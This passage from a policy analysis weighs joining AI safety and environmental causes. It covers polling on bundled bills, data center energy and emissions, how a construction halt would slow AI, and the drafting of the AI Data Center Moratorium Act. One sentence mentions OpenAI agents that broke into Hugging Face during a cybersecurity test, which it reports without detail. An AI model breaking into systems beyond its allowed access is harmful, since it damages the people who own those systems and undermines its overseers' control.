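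If every clause repels its opponents more than it attracts its supporters, as that explanation suggests, adding a clause for each partner makes a bill less popular, even when each clause has majority support. But both studies found that the choice of partner matters and that economic help is one of the safer choices. The moratorium bill's measures to protect workers from AI could therefore be the part that loses it the fewest voters, although Nat Purser and other critics in the AI safety field see them as a burden on the bill.

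### How Republicans learned about the Green New Deal

Participants in such experiments learn about a package from a neutral description and answer before anyone has attacked it. The Green New Deal is a useful check because it was a real package of climate policy and jobs that quickly became famous. *The development of partisan polarization over the Green New Deal* (Gustafson, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2019) treated the package's rise between December 2018 and April 2019 as a natural experiment in how a policy divides the parties.

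The Green New Deal initially had broad support in both parties. In a December 2018 poll by the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication, 64 percent of Republican voters supported it, according to Grist's *Wait, Republicans used to like the Green New Deal*. But 82 percent of those polled had never heard of it by name, so most were responding to the pollster's description. By April 2019, Republicans were much more familiar with the proposal and much more opposed to it, according to the Yale program's *Changes in Awareness of and Support for the Green New Deal* (2019). Opposition was strongest among Republicans who had heard "a lot" about it, while Democratic support stayed high.

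*The development of partisan polarization over the Green New Deal* associates the fall in Republican support with both familiarity and exposure to conservative media. The study can't prove that the coverage caused the fall, because Republicans who already disliked the idea may have followed the news about it more closely. It also can't separate opposition to the package from opposition to its sponsors. Voters might have turned against the job guarantee, against Ocasio-Cortez, who introduced the resolution in the House, or against anything that conservative hosts regularly mocked. McConnell, writing about rural support for climate packages, raises the possibility that the words "Green New Deal" had themselves become a partisan signal.

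Early support for a package is a poor guide to its later support, on AI as much as on climate. If a pollster described the data center moratorium bill neutrally today, many Republicans would probably like it, since they already oppose local data centers and want safety standards for AI. Their support would probably fall once they learned that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez wrote it, but that might hurt a narrow AI safety bill just as much.

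### How well the climate findings fit AI

The climate experiments tested whether adding other causes would make one that already divided the parties more popular. AI safety advocates would be doing the reverse, adding a more divisive cause to one that has broad support, if the 86 percent support for independent standards is a guide. A measure with 86 percent support can gain at most 14 points from being joined to another cause and could lose far more. Support for standards in general doesn't guarantee support for a particular bill, and a licensing law that imposes costs would surely start lower. Still, the more popular an AI measure is on its own, the less it needs to be combined with another cause.

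Environmental rules for data centers may also be easier to accept than climate policy in general. A carbon tax raises home heating bills, while a rule that makes Meta buy clean power raises Meta's costs first. In a February 2026 poll for the campaign group Climate Power, voters supported data centers that run on clean energy by 25 points and opposed those that run on fossil fuels by 16 points (*NEW POLLING*, 2026). Climate Power campaigns for clean energy, so it has an interest in that finding, and the question was about which data centers people would accept, not which AI laws. Still, the result suggests that a clean power requirement would be among the less risky environmental additions.

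Opinions on AI and data centers are newer than opinions on climate change and are changing much faster. Most Americans made up their minds about climate policy years ago, but opposition to a nearby data center nearly doubled in ten months in Politico's polls. An experiment on a joint package run in January 2026 might therefore have given a different result if repeated in October.

### When a package gains more than it loses

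An example shows what a joint bill would have to do. Suppose Democrats and Republicans each make up 40 percent of voters and independents make up 20 percent. Suppose also that 70 percent of Democrats, 60 percent of independents and 50 percent of Republicans support an AI licensing bill. Total support is then 0.4 × 70 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.4 × 50 = 60 percent.

The sponsors then add emission limits for data centers. Democratic support rises by 10 points to 80 percent, Republican support falls by 6 points to 44 percent, and independents don't react. The bill gains 0.4 × 10 = 4 points of the whole electorate and loses 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, so total support rises to 61.6 percent. In general, when independents don't move, the package gains support if

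(Democratic share × Democratic gain) > (Republican share × Republican loss).

When the parties are equal in size, total support rises if it grows more among Democrats than it falls among Republicans. If Republican support had fallen by 15 points, total support would have dropped to 58 percent.

Independents could easily decide the outcome, since an 8-point drop among them would remove 1.6 points from the total and cancel the gain. Such a drop is realistic because Marshall and colleagues found that moderates disliked both the conservative and the social justice additions. A package that repeated their social justice result, with losses on the right and no gain on the left, would be less popular whatever the size of the parties. The 2020 result would make a package more popular everywhere, if Republicans really didn't change their minds. Nobody has yet shown which result an AI bill with emission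 limits would resemble.

A package that gains support nationally can gain none in a Republican-leaning state. In a state with 30 percent Democrats, 20 percent independents and 50 percent Republicans, the original bill has 58 percent support. The same reactions add 0.3 × 10 = 3 points from Democrats and remove 0.5 × 6 = 3 from Republicans, so total support doesn't change. The gap between the parties, however, grows from 20 to 36 points. Republican voters were evenly split on the licensing bill, but a majority opposes the package, and a Republican senator who was willing to vote for licensing has to worry about the next primary.

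## Whether limits on data centers reduce both AI risk and environmental harm

A joint bill can pass and still fail at one of its purposes, especially if it uses a single prohibition for both. Whether halting data center construction can reduce both AI risk and environmental harm depends on how much harm the centers do to the environment and how much AI progress relies on building more of them.

### Electricity and emissions

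Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity worldwide in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body whose energy forecasts are widely used. One terawatt-hour is enough to supply almost 100,000 American homes for a year. The IEA expects data centers to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3 percent of world electricity demand. Their consumption rose 17 percent in 2025, while total electricity demand rose 3 percent. But Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) reports that industry, household appliances and commercial buildings remained the main causes of growth in total demand.

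Data centers use a much larger share of electricity in the United States. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that American data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the country's electricity. The researchers started with the number of servers and chips shipped and the power each one draws, then added cooling and other equipment. Their central forecast for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8 percent, within a range of 9.5 to 15.3 percent. Under that forecast, data centers would account for a third of the growth in American electricity demand between 2024 and 2030.

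Estimates of past electricity use disagree. Canary Media, a clean energy news site, cites nearly 313 TWh for American data centers in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the 192 TWh estimated for 2024. Forecasts also change quickly. In July 2026 one research firm predicted that data centers would need 194 gigawatts by 2035, 83 percent more than it had predicted in December 2025, according to TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035* (2026).

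Still, the environmental groups' claims about electricity are well supported. In a December 2025 letter to Congress, they warned that data centers could soon use as much electricity as 30 million households. Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026) equates 82 TWh with nearly 8 million homes, so 30 million homes would use about 310 TWh. The Berkeley laboratory's central forecast for data center use in 2030 is twice that.

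The load is also spread very unevenly across states. In Oregon, data centers' share of electricity use rose from about 3 percent to about 23 percent in a decade, and Fortune attributes 96 percent of the growth in the state's power sales since 2020 to them. In Virginia they use more than a quarter of all electricity, and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, thinks their share could reach 41 to 59 percent by 2030. A utility in such a state may have to keep old power plants open or build new ones, whatever data centers' share is nationally.

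Data centers' share of carbon emissions is smaller than their share of electricity. A Harvard-led study of 403 American hyperscale sites, the very large ones that big cloud companies use, attributed 25.7 million tons of carbon dioxide to them between May 2024 and April 2025. That is about half a percent of the annual emissions from American energy use, which are a little under 5 billion tons. EconoTimes' *U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers Used 1.8% of Electricity in 2024-25* (2026) also reports the lead researcher's warning that the study's figures may understate current demand. Worldwide, the IEA expects emissions from all data centers to double to about 350 million tons in 2035. That would be about 2 percent of emissions from electricity generation, and less than 1 percent of the roughly 38 billion tons of carbon dioxide that the world's energy use emits now.

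Most of that increase should come before 2030. Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* that gas will supply around 60 percent of the electricity for large American data centers by then, and coal nearly half of the electricity for Chinese AI data centers, while renewable sources will meet around 70 percent of data centers' needs in the European Union. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) report in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that Google's emissions were already 51 percent higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite more efficient equipment and more purchases of renewable energy.

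### Gas turbines and water

Developers often have to wait years for a grid connection, so many now plan to generate their own power. E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* cites the research firm Cleanview's finding that a third of planned American data centers would do so, mostly with gas. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of onsite gas generation may power data centers by 2030, mainly in the United States, although only about a fifth of the American projects have started clearing land or building. An operator that generates its own power has to install 30 to 70 percent more capacity than it needs, so the site keeps running when a turbine fails or demand jumps.

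Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. The best-known dispute is in Memphis, where Elon Musk's company xAI used turbines to power a data center near neighborhoods that already had high cancer risk. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) reports that a community group began its own pollution monitoring and that the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued the company. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the NAACP, estimated in 2025 that the turbines could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, probably more than any other industrial site in the city. This is an opponent's estimate and assumes that all the turbines run. Even the higher figure is only about 0.03 percent of the roughly 7 million tons the whole country emits each year. But the national share is a poor measure of the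 harm, because people living downwind breathe far more of this pollution than the average American.

Claims about national water use are much weaker. The Berkeley laboratory's 2024 report estimated that American data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons on site in 2023. The U.S. Geological Survey put national water withdrawals in 2015 at 322 billion gallons a day, so a year of data center cooling used about as much water as the country withdraws in an hour and twenty minutes. Power plants that supply the data centers consumed about 211 billion gallons more, bringing the total to about 17 hours of withdrawals. Withdrawals include water that users later return to rivers, so this comparison understates data centers' share a little, but on any reasonable measure that share is below 1 percent.

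A single data center can strain a town's water supply. One that evaporates a million gallons a day uses about as much water as 3,300 households at 300 gallons each, and it needs the most in hot weather, when everyone else does too. Operators can avoid much of this water use by recirculating the water or cooling with air, but these methods usually take more electricity. A strict limit on water can therefore increase emissions if the extra power comes from gas.

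### AI's total effect on warming

Counting only the power that data centers use leaves out AI's larger effects on the economy. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) tried to include these effects in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* by adapting DICE, an economic model of climate change that William Nordhaus developed and later revised with Lint Barrage. In DICE, economic activity causes emissions, emissions cause warming, and warming destroys part of the world's output. An imaginary planner then divides each year's remaining output between consumption and investment to make people as well off as possible over time.

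Ye and colleagues added an AI sector whose equipment causes more emissions per dollar than ordinary equipment. In their version of the model,

emissions = (1 − fraction saved by using AI) × (ordinary capital × its carbon intensity + AI capital × its carbon intensity),

before any effort to cut emissions. AI also raises productivity, automates work and helps people adapt to a warmer climate, for example through better flood forecasts. The productivity gains increase emissions indirectly, because a richer economy uses more machines and energy.

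The researchers did not know how much AI would change the economy, so they compared two futures. In one, AI resembles earlier computing and communications technology, and income per person grows by about 2.1 percent a year, compared with 1.8 percent by 2100 without AI. In the other, AI resembles an industrial revolution, and growth reaches 4.1 percent in 2100. Both assume weak climate policy, in which the average world carbon price starts at $6 a ton in 2020 and rises 2.5 percent a year, to about $43 in 2100.

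| Result in 2100 under weak climate policy | Without AI | AI like earlier computing | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual emissions, billion tons | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Added by computing | | 9.9 | 40.4 |
| Added by a larger economy | | 12.8 | 21.2 |
| Saved by using AI | | 8.3 | 12.3 |
| Extra warming | | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |

The savings row can be calculated from the other rows. In the first AI future, for instance, computing and growth add 22.7 billion tons, but total emissions rise by only 14.4 billion, so using AI must save the other 8.3 billion.

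The figure of 0.8°C depends on assumptions that look too pessimistic. The model projects about 3.4°C of total warming without AI and 4.2°C with it, but Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports that global carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025 and that the world is on course for at least 2.4°C. The computing emissions of 40.4 billion tons exceed today's carbon dioxide emissions from all energy use worldwide. To reach that level, companies would have to keep building dirty data centers for decades while AI transformed every other industry. An AI system that could more than double economic growth would presumably also help engineers make clean energy cheaper. The model includes some emissions savings of this kind, but the researchers based their size on studies of much more modest uses.

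The starting emissions figure is also uncertain. Ye and colleagues assumed that the AI sector emitted 220 million tons in about 2020, including emissions from manufacturing equipment, but published estimates for data centers ranged from 38 million to 330 million tons. The 0.1°C result is more credible than the 0.8°C one because it assumes a less extraordinary economy, but it still assumes that governments do almost nothing more about the climate until 2100.

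The study's policy results support a joint campaign much less than its title does. Under weak climate policy, climate costs cancel about a fifth of AI's economic gains in the first future and about a quarter in the second, so AI still leaves people better off in both. With the best carbon tax, those costs cancel only 3.6 percent and 1.1 percent of the gains. Climate policy also makes AI a better investment, because it protects the economy in which AI earns its returns. If governments keep warming below 2°C in the industrial-revolution future, the planner's ideal investment in AI by 2100 rises from 5.1 to 12.7 percent of world output. People who fear superintelligence are unlikely to welcome that recommendation. The model omits the possibility that AI could kill people or escape control, so it can help determine how to pay for AI's emissions but not whether to build AI.

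### Emissions that AI could save

Ye and colleagues assumed that practical uses of AI would cut emissions by 3 billion tons in 2035, a figure midway between two published estimates. That is almost nine times the 350 million tons that the IEA expects data centers to emit that year. If these savings and data center emissions were AI's only effects, AI would help the climate.

AI-driven economic growth probably cancels much of the benefit. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules by 2035, or 3 percent of the world's final energy consumption. It also estimates that this growth could raise energy demand by 1 to 4 percent in the same year. AI could therefore raise or lower total energy use, and the agency thinks that energy policy and energy technology will matter far more than AI's effect on growth. In the DICE study, AI would have to reduce the carbon intensity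 of the whole economy by about 28 percent to offset its own emissions in the first future, and by about 90 percent in the second.

The savings also depend on people using AI well in factories, buildings and power grids. The IEA's survey of energy companies found that a lack of digital skills was the biggest barrier, and policies for sharing data openly cover only 10 percent of the world's electricity consumption. More data centers wouldn't remove either obstacle. The possible savings are therefore a poor reason to oppose a temporary halt, though AI's effect on the whole economy is also a poor reason to support one.

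### How serious the environmental harm is

On present evidence, the environmental harm from data centers is serious in some places but not catastrophic. The strongest complaints are about gas turbines near homes, the load on particular grids, and water supplies in dry areas. Data centers add to the emissions that could eventually cause a catastrophe, as does every other user of fossil fuels, but their share of those emissions looks likely to stay near 1 percent for the next decade.

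Schön and colleagues make the best case that the danger is larger. Their assessment for the German Informatics Society describes systemic environmental risks, which arise when AI becomes part of industries and infrastructure and causes harm that spreads between sectors and may be irreversible. For example, companies might use AI to make a polluting process cheaper and then expand it, which is called a rebound effect. The researchers admit they can't quantify these risks precisely, and they used six expert interviews to illustrate the problems, not to show how common they are.

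A data center halt would be poorly suited to most of these risks, which Schön and colleagues distinguish from AI's direct use of resources. For example, an oil company could use a small AI system in an existing data center to find more oil. The researchers want environmental effects assessed before a company expands major infrastructure and before it releases a model, which is closer to licensing than to a halt.

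People who expect very powerful AI have more reason to worry about the climate results than people who think AI is hype. The DICE study's larger effect occurs only if AI transforms the economy, and critics who expect the AI boom to collapse should also expect data centers' emissions to stop growing. Yet the people most worried about those emissions are often the most skeptical about AI.

### How a construction halt would slow AI

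A halt would slow AI by limiting compute, so developers would need longer to train a large model or run the experiments that lead to a better one. The growth of compute suggests that an effective limit could matter a great deal. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, chips sold in the past year provide about 60 percent of all the computing power ever sold (1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6). If a government kept every new chip switched off for a year, the world would have less than half the capacity it would otherwise have had.

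A construction halt would fall far short of that. Existing data centers would keep running, including xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest operating AI data center in September 2026 at an estimated 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI. A halt might also exempt sites already under construction, in which case little would change for the first year or so. Brookings criticizes state and local moratoriums because, it says, they won't slow projects already underway.

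Operators could also put better chips into existing data centers, unless the law forbade upgrades. Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) attributes most of the growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents to newer chips. If AI chips last about five years, as Smith and colleagues assume, operators would replace a fair number of them during even a short halt. Each new chip may need more power, and the site's grid connection would limit how many an operator could install. But newer chips can do far more calculations with the same electricity.

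Better algorithms would also help developers keep improving their models during a halt. The IEA reports that the energy AI needs for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, thanks to better software and hardware. The capability of models trained in the same building wouldn't necessarily grow tenfold a year, because more capable models need more calculations and researchers need chips to test new algorithms. But some efficiency gains would continue during a halt, and a shortage of chips would give developers a stronger reason to look for them. Developers could also divert chips from customers to research, which would reduce their income but protect the work that AI safety advocates most want to slow.

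### Projects that move

Local opposition has stopped many data centers without obviously slowing the industry. Understanding AI reports that the climate news site Heatmap counted more than 25 projects that developers canceled in 2025 after local opposition. These projects would have involved more than $50 billion in spending, and about 40 percent of contested projects ended this way. The largest technology companies made more than $400 billion in capital investments that year, and the IEA expects that figure to rise by another 75 percent in 2026. The canceled spending equals about an eighth of the 2025 total, but the share for a single year was probably smaller because developers would have spent the money over several years.

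Some canceled projects also reappear elsewhere. The developer that withdrew from Matthews, North Carolina, then proposed a data center in Stokes County. One reader of the newsletter doubted that this was the same project, because the new site covers 1,800 acres instead of 120 and is beside a coal power plant. If the reader is right about the site, the opposition in Matthews protected the town but didn't help the climate.

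A national halt would prevent companies from moving projects between states, but they could still build abroad. OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt data center in the United Arab Emirates in May 2025. The effect on emissions would depend on the foreign power supply. Moving a project from gas power in Texas to a European country with plenty of renewable power would lower emissions, while moving it to a grid that relied on coal would raise them.

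Moving data centers abroad is more clearly harmful to AI safety. American officials can inspect a data center in Texas and order its operator to stop, but they need another government's cooperation for one in a Persian Gulf country. Export controls on chips could prevent such moves if officials could enforce them. A halt only in the United States would also leave foreign developers free to continue, and some might catch up with American companies. If they did, more developers would be near the frontier when the halt ended, and a later agreement to slow down would be harder to negotiate.

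### Stored chips and a later jump

Chip factories could keep working during a halt to data center construction. Understanding AI quotes an observation in Wired that many of the factories making servers and electrical equipment for data centers face almost no opposition. AI companies could stockpile this hardware and secure power plants and grid connections during the halt, then install everything quickly once the law allowed it.

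Suppose an AI company has 100 units of compute and would normally have 250 a year later. During a 12-month halt, it stays at 100 but stores the chips for the other 150. If it installs them within two months after the halt ends, its compute grows 2.5-fold. Its researchers might then train a much more capable model without the intermediate ones that would have revealed dangerous abilities earlier. AI safety researchers call this accumulated potential an overhang. The company would still have lost a year of using the extra chips, but evaluators would have less time to adjust to its next model.

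This example exaggerates the jump. Chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, so few companies would want to store tens of billions of dollars' worth without knowing when the halt would end. They would probably cancel some orders, and manufacturers would then build fewer factories. The IEA expects high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to remain scarce until at least the end of 2027, which would also limit stockpiling. A long halt with no fixed end would cause less stockpiling than a 12-month halt, because a known end date lets companies plan.

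### The length of the delay

A simple formula shows what supporters of a halt have to assume:

delay = length of the halt × share of progress that depends on new domestic compute.

If the share is 0.5, AI progresses at half its normal speed during the halt, so after 12 months it is 6 months behind. The calculation below is an illustration and not a forecast. Its last column assumes that companies later recover half of the lost time, for instance by installing chips they had stored.

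| Share of progress that depends on new domestic compute | Delay from a 12-month halt | Delay if companies recover half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 3 months |
| 0.8 | 9.6 months | 4.8 months |

Nobody has measured the share, and it would change during a halt. At first it might be close to zero if companies could finish the sites they had started. It would rise as they filled their existing buildings and ran out of easy improvements. A two-year halt could therefore cause more than twice the delay of a one-year halt, if companies could not move abroad. The AI safety advocate who criticized the moratorium in March 2026 expected a one-year halt to delay frontier AI by only months, which is consistent with most of the table.

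On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced a much narrower pause than a national halt: it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7 percent of six weeks. The effect is small because other companies are still training models and Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research. A national halt would bind every American developer and should have a larger effect per week, but developers could still train new models in their existing data centers, which Anthropic chose not to do during its pause.

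The delay would also help more if people used it to prepare. Six months could be enough for evaluators to develop better tests or for Congress to pass a licensing law. But if everyone just waited, the same dangerous model would arrive six months later.

A 12-month halt would have a modest effect on emissions too. American data centers' electricity use grows by an average of 76 TWh a year between 2024 and 2030 in the Berkeley laboratory's central forecast. The Harvard-led study's figures imply about 0.31 million tons of carbon dioxide per TWh. Keeping data centers one year behind their forecast growth would therefore avoid about 24 million tons a year, or half a percent of American emissions from energy. The figure could be higher because many new sites will rely on gas. But the savings would shrink if companies built abroad, and would end once companies caught up with their earlier plans.

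So relocation and catching up weaken both the climate and the AI safety arguments for a halt. A halt would do more for both goals than a short national one if it lasted until permanent rules were ready and was either international or backed by effective export controls.

### Cleaner power and safer models

The two aims differ most clearly over clean energy, which would meet most of the environmental objections to a data center without making its models any safer. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* projects that gas will provide most of the new electricity supply for American data centers under its reference policies, but finds that companies' commitments to carbon-free energy would shift investment toward low-emission generation and storage. Negotiators at the UN climate talks in November 2026 launched a voluntary pledge to power AI with cleaner energy, although EconoTimes reports that the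 American companies leading the construction boom had not signed it.

More efficient chips can put the two aims in conflict. A chip that does twice as many calculations per kilowatt-hour halves the emissions from a fixed amount of computing. But a developer with a limited power supply can use such chips to do twice as much computing, and so train a more capable model for the same emissions. Environmental regulators would want to encourage these chips. An official trying to limit compute would want to count calculations instead of kilowatt-hours, because a limit on power alone allows more computing every time chips improve.

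The two goals also conflict over the size of data centers. A few enormous sites are relatively easy for AI inspectors to find and monitor, but they concentrate noise, air pollution and power demand in a few places. Many small sites would spread the burden on neighbors and local grids but make it harder to see who was training which models, particularly if developers learned to link sites for a single training run.

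Rules on AI models can likewise do little for the environment. If Congress banned the training of frontier models, data centers could still handle video, banking, online shopping and cloud storage. They could also keep running existing AI models, which takes a great deal of power. In the Berkeley study, assuming that servers use more electricity to run finished models raises total projected American data center demand in 2030 from 649 to 782 TWh. A training ban would probably reduce emissions somewhat, because it might discourage investors from paying for new sites, but neighbors of an existing data center would notice little difference.

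A strict clean-power rule could reduce both AI risk and environmental harm for a few years. If Congress required every new data center to have its own new supply of low-emission electricity before opening, developers would have to wait for reactors, batteries or grid connections, and many could no longer use gas turbines to avoid the wait. This would slow the growth of compute and cut pollution. But climate campaigners want clean power to become easier to build, and as it did, the rule would slow AI less.

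## What joined aims do to American bills and laws

Anyone drafting a law that addresses both AI risk and environmental harm has to decide what triggers it, who enforces it and what would satisfy it. The most complete American attempt is the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which Sanders introduced as S. 4214 on March 25, 2026. Ocasio-Cortez's House version is H.R. 9442. The Senate text is short, and a few phrases determine most of its effect.

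### What the bill would stop

The bill's official title describes a halt to construction until Congress passes a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". The title doesn't mention the environment, and neither do most of the findings, the opening passage where Congress gives its reasons for a law.

The bill's findings contain sixteen items, mostly statements by technology executives and scientists. Six are mainly about AI or robots replacing workers, such as a prediction by Ford's chief executive that AI will eliminate half of American white-collar jobs within a decade. In another, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. Six more are calls for regulation or a pause, including one for a ban on superintelligence, which the bill does not impose. Only one item is about a data center, a site in Louisiana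 that, according to the U.S. Senate text, is the size of Manhattan and will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. The findings also give the net worth of five billionaires. They contain nothing about water, air pollution or the climate.

Findings create no duties, but judges and officials consult them when a provision is unclear. This bill's findings would not help an official work out what it means by harm to the environment. The sponsors would probably answer that voters already complain about water and electricity, while many members of Congress still need convincing that AI itself is dangerous.

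The bill covers sites that develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define. It also covers any site of more than 20 megawatts with dense racks or liquid cooling, whatever the site computes, so it would include some machines that have little to do with commercial AI. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Frontier supercomputer, on which scientists have run detailed climate simulations, is liquid-cooled and draws more than 20 megawatts at full load. The bill has no exemption for research. It treats connected sites under common control as one, so a company couldn't avoid the 20-megawatt threshold by dividing a 60-megawatt campus into four small buildings.

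A site's power is a rough guide to the models that a developer could train there. The time needed is

training time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per second per chip).

A 20-megawatt data center can run about 14,000 chips if each uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a realistic rate for Nvidia's widely used H100, the site needs about 200 days to perform 10^26 operations, the amount above which California law treats a model as a frontier model. Newer chips would take less time. The 20-megawatt line therefore has some technical basis, but a site above it might only ever stream video, and a developer could train the most dangerous model yet in a much larger data center that already exists.

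The sponsors could reasonably reply that a grid connection is much easier to measure than a model's danger. That is a good reason to use power to find the sites that matter, but a weaker reason to leave out a second trigger based on the models.

The halt would cover more than new projects. Under the bill, work to build or upgrade AI data centers may not "commence or proceed", so crews would have to stop work at half-finished sites. The ban on upgrades would also keep operators from putting better chips into existing data centers.

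But the bill doesn't define upgrading either, and its definition of a data center includes the equipment. An operator that replaced gas turbines with batteries, or installed cooling that recirculates its water, might be breaking the law. Neighbors who supported the bill because of a site's pollution could find that it kept the polluting equipment in place. The sponsors might reply that operators would abuse an exemption for cleaner equipment, since better cooling lets them install more powerful chips. Limiting the exemption to changes that add no computing capacity would avoid most of that problem.

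### Eight conditions for ending the halt

Construction could resume only after Congress passed one or more laws meeting eight requirements, which the bill groups under three headings.

| Subject | What the later laws must ensure | What the bill leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI products | Federal review and approval before release | Which products, which agency and how much risk is acceptable |
| Jobs | Policies to prevent AI from displacing workers | Whether any job losses are acceptable |
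| Wealth | AI companies' wealth is shared with Americans | How much, and by what means |
| Utility bills | New or upgraded sites don't raise consumers' bills | How to separate a site's effect from other causes |
| Environment | These sites don't worsen climate change or harm the environment | Any numerical limit or method of counting |
| Local consent | Affected communities can approve or reject a site | Who belongs to an affected community |
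| Subsidies | No government subsidy for building, upgrading or running a site | Whether ordinary tax breaks count |
| Labor | Union jobs with prevailing wages, apprenticeships and project labor agreements | Relatively little |

Construction would remain illegal until Congress had dealt with all eight conditions, so even a perfectly clean electric grid wouldn't end the halt by itself. If Congress passed the licensing system in Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, it might meet the first condition, but the other seven would remain. The two rival AI bills before Congress in December 2026 probably wouldn't meet even the first, since they rely on a power to block models.

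If each of the eight conditions had an independent 80 percent chance of becoming law, the chance of all eight passing would be 0.8^8, or about 17 percent. They aren't independent, since one determined majority could pass them together, and the halt would put pressure on Congress to act. But the whole list can't be more likely to pass than its least likely condition. If there is a one-in-ten chance that Congress will require union labor at every new site, the list has at most a one-in-ten chance, even if senators become much more worried about superintelligence.

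The sponsors would presumably defend the list as a guarantee that no coalition partner is left out. AI safety advocates who mainly want to stop the growth of compute may like a halt that is very hard to end, but those who want a competent regulator have more reason to worry, because the bill doesn't create one and a dispute over wages could delay it for years. Congress could still pass an AI licensing law in the meantime, but supporters of the halt would have to decide whether to give up some of their bargaining power.

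The condition on AI products requires the government to find them "safe and effective", a standard from American drug law. Officials can test whether a painkiller relieves pain, but people use a general AI model for thousands of purposes, so it is unclear what "effective" would mean. The condition has no threshold, so read literally it covers a photo filter as well as a frontier model. Yet it applies only when a company releases a product. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a cybersecurity test, so approval at release might not have stopped them. The sponsors could say that a later law would settle the details, and that any threshold they wrote in 2026 would soon be out of date. California's legislature addressed the risk of outdated thresholds by having a state department review the definitions in its AI law every year.

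The environmental condition is the hardest to apply, because it contains no number. A 100-megawatt data center running at 80 percent of capacity uses about 0.7 TWh a year, which causes about 0.22 million tons of carbon dioxide at the average emission rate that the Harvard-led study's figures imply. Under a strict reading, the site fails. But the operator might buy enough solar certificates to match its annual use and report zero emissions, although the site would still rely on gas plants at night. If officials compared supply and demand hour by hour and found that solar power covered half the load, they would attribute 0.11 million tons to the site. The bill gives no reason to prefer any of these answers. Even a site with its own wind farm needs concrete and steel, whose production adds to emissions.

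The moratorium bill doesn't tell any agency to turn its goals into numbers and leaves everything to a future Congress. Its sponsors might point out that Congress often sets a goal and leaves the numbers to experts, as it did with air quality standards in the Clean Air Act, but that law told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set those standards.

Even if later laws met all eight conditions, the halt would continue until one of those laws expressly ended it. This is sensible drafting, because otherwise companies could start building and ask a judge to rule that Congress had done enough. But a weaker law could also end the halt, so the conditions are better understood as a promise among the bill's supporters than as a test a court would apply. Because the promise is vague, it would be easier to break, and environmental groups would have no number to point to if the final law disappointed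 them.

A simpler design could keep both aims but let Congress complete them separately. A halt on new gas-powered sites could end when Congress passed pollution and electricity rules, and a limit on training frontier models could end when it passed a licensing law. The partners would lose much of their leverage over each other's demands, and that leverage may be the main attraction of the present design for its sponsors. But Sanders himself wrote a separate bill on superintelligence and advanced AI six months later.

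### Reports without models, exports without an end

The bill would act on data centers immediately and leave nearly everything about AI models to later laws. The reports it requires from the Department of Energy also focus on data centers rather than models. The department would have to publish information on each site's water, energy, emissions, chemicals, noise, financing, wages and benefits, jobs created, and land and utility agreements. It would not have to publish the number of chips, the size of the largest training run, the companies renting the computing power, or any safety incidents. Readers could estimate a site's computing power from its electricity use but would learn nothing about what the models there can do.

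The Energy Department is a plausible choice to collect data on AI models, although the bill's defenders would probably say that its expertise is in energy and that a future AI regulator should do this work. The department's nuclear security staff have already helped test whether AI models reveal weapons knowledge. The bill would also let the department issue subpoenas and carry out inspections, but staff inspecting a frontier developer's data center would have no duty to ask about anything except the building.

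The department may be unable to supply one required part of the report, a certification that each data center has used no federal, state or local subsidies. Many existing sites have had tax breaks, so the department could not truthfully publish the certification for them. New York exempts data centers from some sales taxes, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026), and Arizona has suspended only new breaks of this kind.

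The bill also sets no fines, even for building during the halt. The Energy Department could make future permits depend on compliance, but that is a distant threat to a company that can't build anyway. A narrower bill from Representative Eugene Vindman, a Virginia Democrat, has stronger enforcement. Edwards (2026) reports in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* that it would require operators themselves to disclose their ownership, their energy and water use, and any costs that might reach other customers, with fines of up to $1 million a day. Operators would also have to report any nondisclosure agreements with public officials and whether a site is within 1,000 feet of a school, hospital, national park or home. Vindman's bill does not address catastrophic AI risk, but its reporting rules could improve the joint bill without weakening either aim.

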